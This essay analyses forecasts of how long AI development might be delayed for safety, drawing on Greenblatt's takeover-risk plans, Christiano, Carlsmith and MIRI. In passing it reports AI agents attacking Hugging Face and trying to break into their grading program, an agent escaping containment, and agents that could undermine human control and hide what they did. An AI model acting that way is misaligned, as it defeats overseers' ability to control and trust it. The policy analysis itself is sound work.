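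A forecast can also change what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues present their 2027 date as a reason to pause urgently. If governments took that advice, a Superhuman AI Researcher might not arrive until the 2030s, and the date would look wrong to anyone who had forgotten that it assumed no pause. A forecast of failure can instead make failure more likely. A diplomat who reads that a treaty has a 5% chance may decide not to spend a year negotiating one.

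## Why do some researchers expect months of delay and others years?

Most researchers who call for years of delay don't expect to get them. Those who give probabilities usually consider a short delay most likely and a long one unlikely but worth hoping for. They differ mainly in how likely they think a long delay is and in what they recommend using the time for.

### A scale from ten years to almost nothing

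In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, described five levels of political will and a plan for each. The levels make a useful scale because Greenblatt recommends what safety-minded people should do at each one and separately estimates the probability that they will face it.

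| Plan | Who makes time for safety work | Time available | Chance | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, under a strong agreement | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company, by using up its lead | 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support | Little or none | 45% | 45% |
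| E | Hardly anyone | None | 15% | 75% |

The chances appear in a table that Charbel Raphael, a critic of the plans, used to calculate the overall takeover risk. Multiplying each plan's chance by its takeover risk and adding the results gives 38%. Plans D and E account for more than four fifths of that.

The scale also implies a rough forecast of delay. If Plan B means two years of delay, Plan C five and a half months, and Plans D and E none, the average is about ten months, even though there is a 60% chance of almost no delay. The chance of a year or more is 15%, close to the 19% that the Swift Centre's panel gave about a year later. The two forecasts are not fully comparable, because Greenblatt estimated how much time people could spend on safety, while the panel estimated how much later very capable AI would arrive.

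Six of those ten months come from Plan A, which would last ten years but which Greenblatt gives only a 5% chance. The AI Futures Project gives a 5% to 20% chance to something like its own Plan A, which also lasts ten years. At 20%, Plan A alone would add two years to the average. Two researchers could therefore agree that the most likely outcome is almost no delay, while one reports an average delay of ten months and the other more than two years.

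Greenblatt made these estimates nine months before the attack on Hugging Face. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both given up some time for safety, which looks more like a weak version of Plan C than like Plan D.

A US government that wanted one to three years under Plan B would have to slow Chinese developers too, as charbel raphael pointed out, because the US lead is probably less than a year. Greenblatt replied briefly and mentioned sabotaging Chinese AI companies. charbel raphael then asked the chatbot Claude to reconsider the takeover risk under Plan B, and it raised the figure from 13% to about 27%. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, but the objection is sound, because Plan B offers hardly more time than Plan C unless China slows down as well.

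Greenblatt concludes that people should work mainly on Plans C and D. The table supports this, since moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C would lower the overall risk by 2.5 points, while moving the same amount from Plan B to Plan A would lower it by only 0.6.

Under Plan C, a company has to decide when to use up its lead by slowing down. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes the technical plan for the *AI 2040* scenario, favors doing so late. The company would accept some risk of losing control at earlier stages to have more time before the handoff, when people let AI systems take over the safety research. It might have to slow down earlier if its methods for controlling untrusted AI would fail before the handoff.

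Plan D involves hardly any delay. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, described the situation behind it, where a few employees worry about misalignment and have a small budget. He recommended working now on safety techniques that such a team could afford. If the leading company is irresponsible, more careful companies behind it should perhaps prioritize safety research that the leader can easily adopt over making their own systems safer.

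### Christiano's forecasts since 2022

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he agreed that there may be no fire alarm. He thought people would probably not reach a strong consensus about catastrophically risky AI until it posed "a meaningful existential risk per year". Even if they did agree, he saw a good chance that the world would respond "in a totally unproductive way".

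Christiano's later estimates suggest that the yearly risk is now meaningful. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Ten weeks later, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, attributes his greater concern partly to METR's report on Anthropic and to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

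Christiano has not forecast how long a delay will last, but his numbers imply that he expects some slowing. He thinks the risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers went ahead at full speed, so his 10% estimate must allow for some chance that they don't. He also thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, though he didn't say how many of them do. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) is gloomier and thinks developers probably won't slow down significantly.

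### How long to wait depends on what the time is for

Christiano thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which would take at least some months and possibly 6 to 12. He admits few people share this view. According to Constantin, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work.

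His argument is partly about keeping a longer delay possible. Suppose a company builds a very dangerous model next year and holds it back for safety reasons. If a rival steals the model, the rival can carry on from the same point, and the company loses both its lead and its reason to wait. With better security now, a company would give up much less by pausing later.

Amodei would use a delay to study today's models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In his second essay, he writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. In both cases he is describing what a delay could achieve, and he doesn't forecast that one will happen.

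Lifland takes Amodei to mean that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, and disagrees. He thinks researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI systems. A slowdown of many years would outlast the US lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together.

Even Lifland's call for many years of delay is conditional. He wants companies to pause AI research and development now, while the governments negotiate, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If talks fail and the Chinese government is determined to race regardless, he would want US companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. That would be roughly Plan B on Greenblatt's scale.

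Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree about how quickly alignment research can progress, a factual question with little evidence on either side. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. But Lifland's "many years" also rests largely on judgment, since nobody has yet solved alignment and there is no past case to base an estimate on.

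Joe Carlsmith would use the time gained by a delay mainly for alignment research by AI systems, because human researchers are scarce and slow. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) treats restraint as one of three things developers need, along with progress on safety and the ability to tell how dangerous a system is. He expects a wiser, better-coordinated civilization would hold back superintelligence for several years. In the real world, he thinks a large coalition of countries that controlled AI chips could probably prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

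Carlsmith's estimate of "a few years" is for how long an agreement could last once countries had made it. He doesn't claim that countries will form such a coalition, so reading the estimate as a forecast of delay would make him sound much more optimistic than he is. He thinks it fairly likely that governments will pass domestic rules with real force as AI transforms the economy, but he isn't sure the rules would be strong enough.

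Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI want the longest delay. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. They think governments could still prevent it with sufficiently aggressive policies. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, don't believe today's researchers are clever enough to solve alignment. They would use the delay to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people could work on the problem.

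Carlsmith expects that most ways of using enhanced people to do alignment research would take more than a decade. Researchers would have to invent the enhancement methods and produce the enhanced people, who would then need time to do the research. Simulating human brains on computers might be faster, but he thinks this is still far off, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

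The long delay is again a recommendation rather than a forecast. According to Carlsmith, many people who focus on stopping AI development admit that they are extremely unlikely to succeed, but still think it is humanity's best chance.

### Will misalignment show before it is dangerous?

A long delay is more likely if AI systems misbehave openly while they are still too weak to do lasting harm, as happened in 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to break into the program that was grading them, and other companies found milder cases. Christiano had long thought that training agents to maximize reward could in theory lead them to undermine human control and hide what they had done. He now thinks public evidence from recent incidents suggests that the danger is more than theoretical.

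Visible misalignment causes a long delay only if it is also hard to fix. If developers can fix each problem in two weeks, they will pause for two weeks. If the problem keeps coming back, they may have to wait much longer, or a government may make them. The worst case for safety is misalignment that seems fixed but isn't, since the delay would then be short and the danger would remain.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on this point. Another OpenAI agent escaped in September despite the company's new security measures, but this containment failure doesn't show how hard it is to train agents that don't try to escape. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment probably isn't mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong during very fast progress.

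AI's good behavior in everyday use also makes the danger harder to see. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem "pretty nice". If this is good evidence that far more capable systems will also treat people well, there is less reason for a long delay. If it isn't, hundreds of millions of pleasant conversations may still persuade voters that no delay is needed.

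### How fast will capabilities grow?

Slow progress gives governments time to respond. It also gives people time to argue about each incident and learn from it before the next, more dangerous system arrives.

Kokotajlo estimated a greater than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil estimated about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. According to Patel, they agreed that even a 20% chance is high enough to require a serious plan.

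Even a large disagreement about when the explosion will come may change a forecast of delay only modestly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments have a 10% chance of imposing a delay of at least a year if the explosion comes before 2029, and a 40% chance if it comes later or not at all. The overall chance of such a delay is then 34% if an early explosion has a 20% chance, and 25% if it has a 50% chance, a difference of nine points. People whose forecasts differ by more than that probably also disagree about how governments behave.

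The pace would matter much more once an explosion had begun. Christiano thinks that within six months of fully automating AI research, companies could make more algorithmic progress than they have in the nearly ten years since researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That would be about 18 times the average pace since then, or roughly four months' worth of progress each week. A legislature that needed a year to pass a law could not respond in time, but a company that could stop the same day might if somebody noticed the danger.

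The acceleration that METR reported in 2026 makes a long delay less likely by leaving less time to arrange one, but it also alarmed people. Fast progress was one of the two reasons Amodei decided to support pacing, and it helped change Christiano's estimate. The net effect on delay depends on whether alarm spreads faster than capabilities grow. Alarm has spread quickly among people who work on AI, but much more slowly among politicians.

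Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who set out their position in November 2026, expect people and organizations to set the pace of AI's effects, even if capabilities keep improving quickly. They are predicting slow adoption, which differs from the delay that Greenblatt or Lifland has in mind because it would happen without any response to risk. For example, hospitals might take eight years to adopt a model because doctors have to change how they work.

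Slow adoption would still make a deliberate delay easier to arrange, because institutions would have longer to act. It would also weaken the case for a delay, because politicians who see AI changing the economy gradually may reasonably conclude that ordinary regulation can keep up. They could be wrong, since the pace of change in the wider economy may not reflect the pace inside AI companies.

### Can rivals check each other?

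A delay of more than a year probably requires the United States and China to slow down together, and neither will do so for long if it thinks the other is cheating. Long delays are therefore much more plausible if each country can check what the other is doing.

Computing power is the easier part to check, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and training a frontier model takes large data centers that use a lot of electricity. Carlsmith thinks inspections, chips that report their location, and limits on how chips communicate could help. If cooperation broke down, countries might threaten to attack forbidden data centers. He also considers building approved data centers in places that are easy to attack, so that each side could trust the other to keep its word.

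Secret research on algorithms is much harder to detect than new data centers. One country could not easily rule out that the other had a small government team working on better methods with hidden chips, and surveillance thorough enough to find every such team would be frightening. This is Carlsmith's main reason for thinking that a delay of a few years is feasible but a delay of decades may not be. As algorithms improve, a developer also needs fewer chips, so an agreement would have to keep lowering its limits.

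Rival countries may also lack a neutral party to judge whether development can safely continue. Within a country, a company can submit a safety case to a regulator that keeps its secrets and doesn't build AI itself. But if US officials had to explain a new model's design to an international body with Chinese staff, they would assume that China would soon have the design. The leading country would then lose its advantage in algorithms every time it asked for permission.

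Carlsmith sees several ways around this, each with a drawback. Countries could share their methods freely, which the leader would strongly oppose. They could ban further development, which would be simpler but would leave no way to end the delay safely. AI systems might be able to check a safety case without revealing its secrets, but someone would first have to establish that those systems were trustworthy.

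Good checks are also useless if one side doesn't want a deal. Carlsmith credits Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, with emphasizing that a leader who doesn't believe in misalignment may rush regardless of what anyone else does. Such a leader would not prefer a joint slowdown even if it were perfectly enforceable, though more evidence of danger might change their mind.

The evidence from 2026 so far supports a forecast of months much better than one of ten years. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July open letter signed by AI company employees, says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. One signer added that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". OpenAI and Anthropic have since let outside evaluators work inside the companies, which could help enforce a domestic slowdown. The US and Chinese governments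 have agreed to talk, but neither inspects the other's data centers.

### Do worse incidents bring longer delays?

People who hope for a long delay often assume that the response will grow with the danger. They argue that if a harmless attack led to a delay of weeks, one that killed thousands of people might lead to a delay of years.

OpenAI has not always responded more strongly to more serious incidents. It paused only some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, but stopped training and running its most capable models after the far less serious escape in September. Anthropic's later delay did not follow an incident.

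Companies may be responding to the accumulation of warnings and the growing capability of their models, rather than to the harm each incident causes. If so, delays could keep getting longer even without a disaster. Alternatively, OpenAI may have been embarrassed by a second escape so soon after promising better security. There have been too few incidents to tell which explanation is right.

AI companies' public positions have changed faster than their practices. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours on a Saturday in September. But only two of them are known to have postponed training for safety reasons since July, and those postponements lasted weeks.

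Nobody knows how governments would respond to an AI disaster with many deaths, because there hasn't been one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the effort they want with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. Carlsmith takes this as evidence that humanity can do enormous things when the stakes are clear. But the Allies were fighting other countries, and the war led them to build new weapons as fast as possible. After an AI disaster, a government might decide it needs its own AI systems to defend itself, which is the kind of unproductive response Christiano feared in 2022.

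There is also a case for not pausing too early. Patel subtitled the Kokotajlo and Erdil interview with a line from it: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." On this view, a pause before most people saw the danger would have weak support and might end before it was most useful. The risk of waiting is that the event that makes people understand could be one they can't recover from.

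### More time or more safety work?

A short delay may be better than a long one if a larger share of research goes to safety. Suppose a dangerous capability is one year away. If the world delays it by five years and devotes 4% of its research effort to safety, the safety work done before the capability arrives equals 0.24 years of the world's total research effort (6 years × 4%). With a delay of only six months but 20% devoted to safety, the total is 0.30 years (1.5 years × 20%). The shorter delay may also be easier to achieve, since it doesn't require rival countries to trust each other for five years.

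Greenblatt's figures support this view. Going from Plan E to Plan D lowers the takeover risk from 75% to 45% with almost no delay, because a small team is working seriously on the problem. Going from Plan D to Plan C lowers it by another 25 points and takes two to nine months. Plan B removes seven more points, and Plan A, which lasts about eight years longer, removes only another six. The extra time accounts for only part of these reductions, because people also put more effort into safety under the more ambitious plans.

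How much delay is worthwhile depends partly on whose interests count. Carlsmith discusses an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that counts only people alive today, who might live much longer if safe superintelligence arrived soon. Bostrom assumes each of them has a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year, so a further year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by roughly 2.5 percentage points. He concludes that the best delay is a few years at most, even if the risk starts at 99%, because the benefit of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls.

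On Greenblatt's scale, moving from Plan C to Plan B lowers the risk by about 4.5 points per year of delay, which passes Bostrom's test, but moving from Plan B to Plan A lowers it by only about 0.75 points per year, which fails. Carlsmith thinks the test's 2.5% threshold is too high and uses 0.75%, at which Plan A's extra years would about break even. He also gives a lot of weight to future generations, for whom the main risk of waiting is that another catastrophe ends civilization first. He puts that risk at 0.1% per year, and by that standard the extra eight years are clearly worth it.

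Carlsmith also disagrees with people who would give up technical alignment research and work only on stopping AI. He thinks this research could help with or without a long delay, especially if it shows how to make AI systems safe enough to do alignment research themselves. If a delay ends sooner than planned, people will have only the safety work done by then to rely on.

If, as MIRI believes, today's researchers can't solve alignment however many of them there are, the risk would hardly fall in the first few years of a delay, even with a large safety budget. It would fall only once smarter people had worked on the problem for some time. A two-year delay would therefore hardly help, but a thirty-year delay might save everyone.
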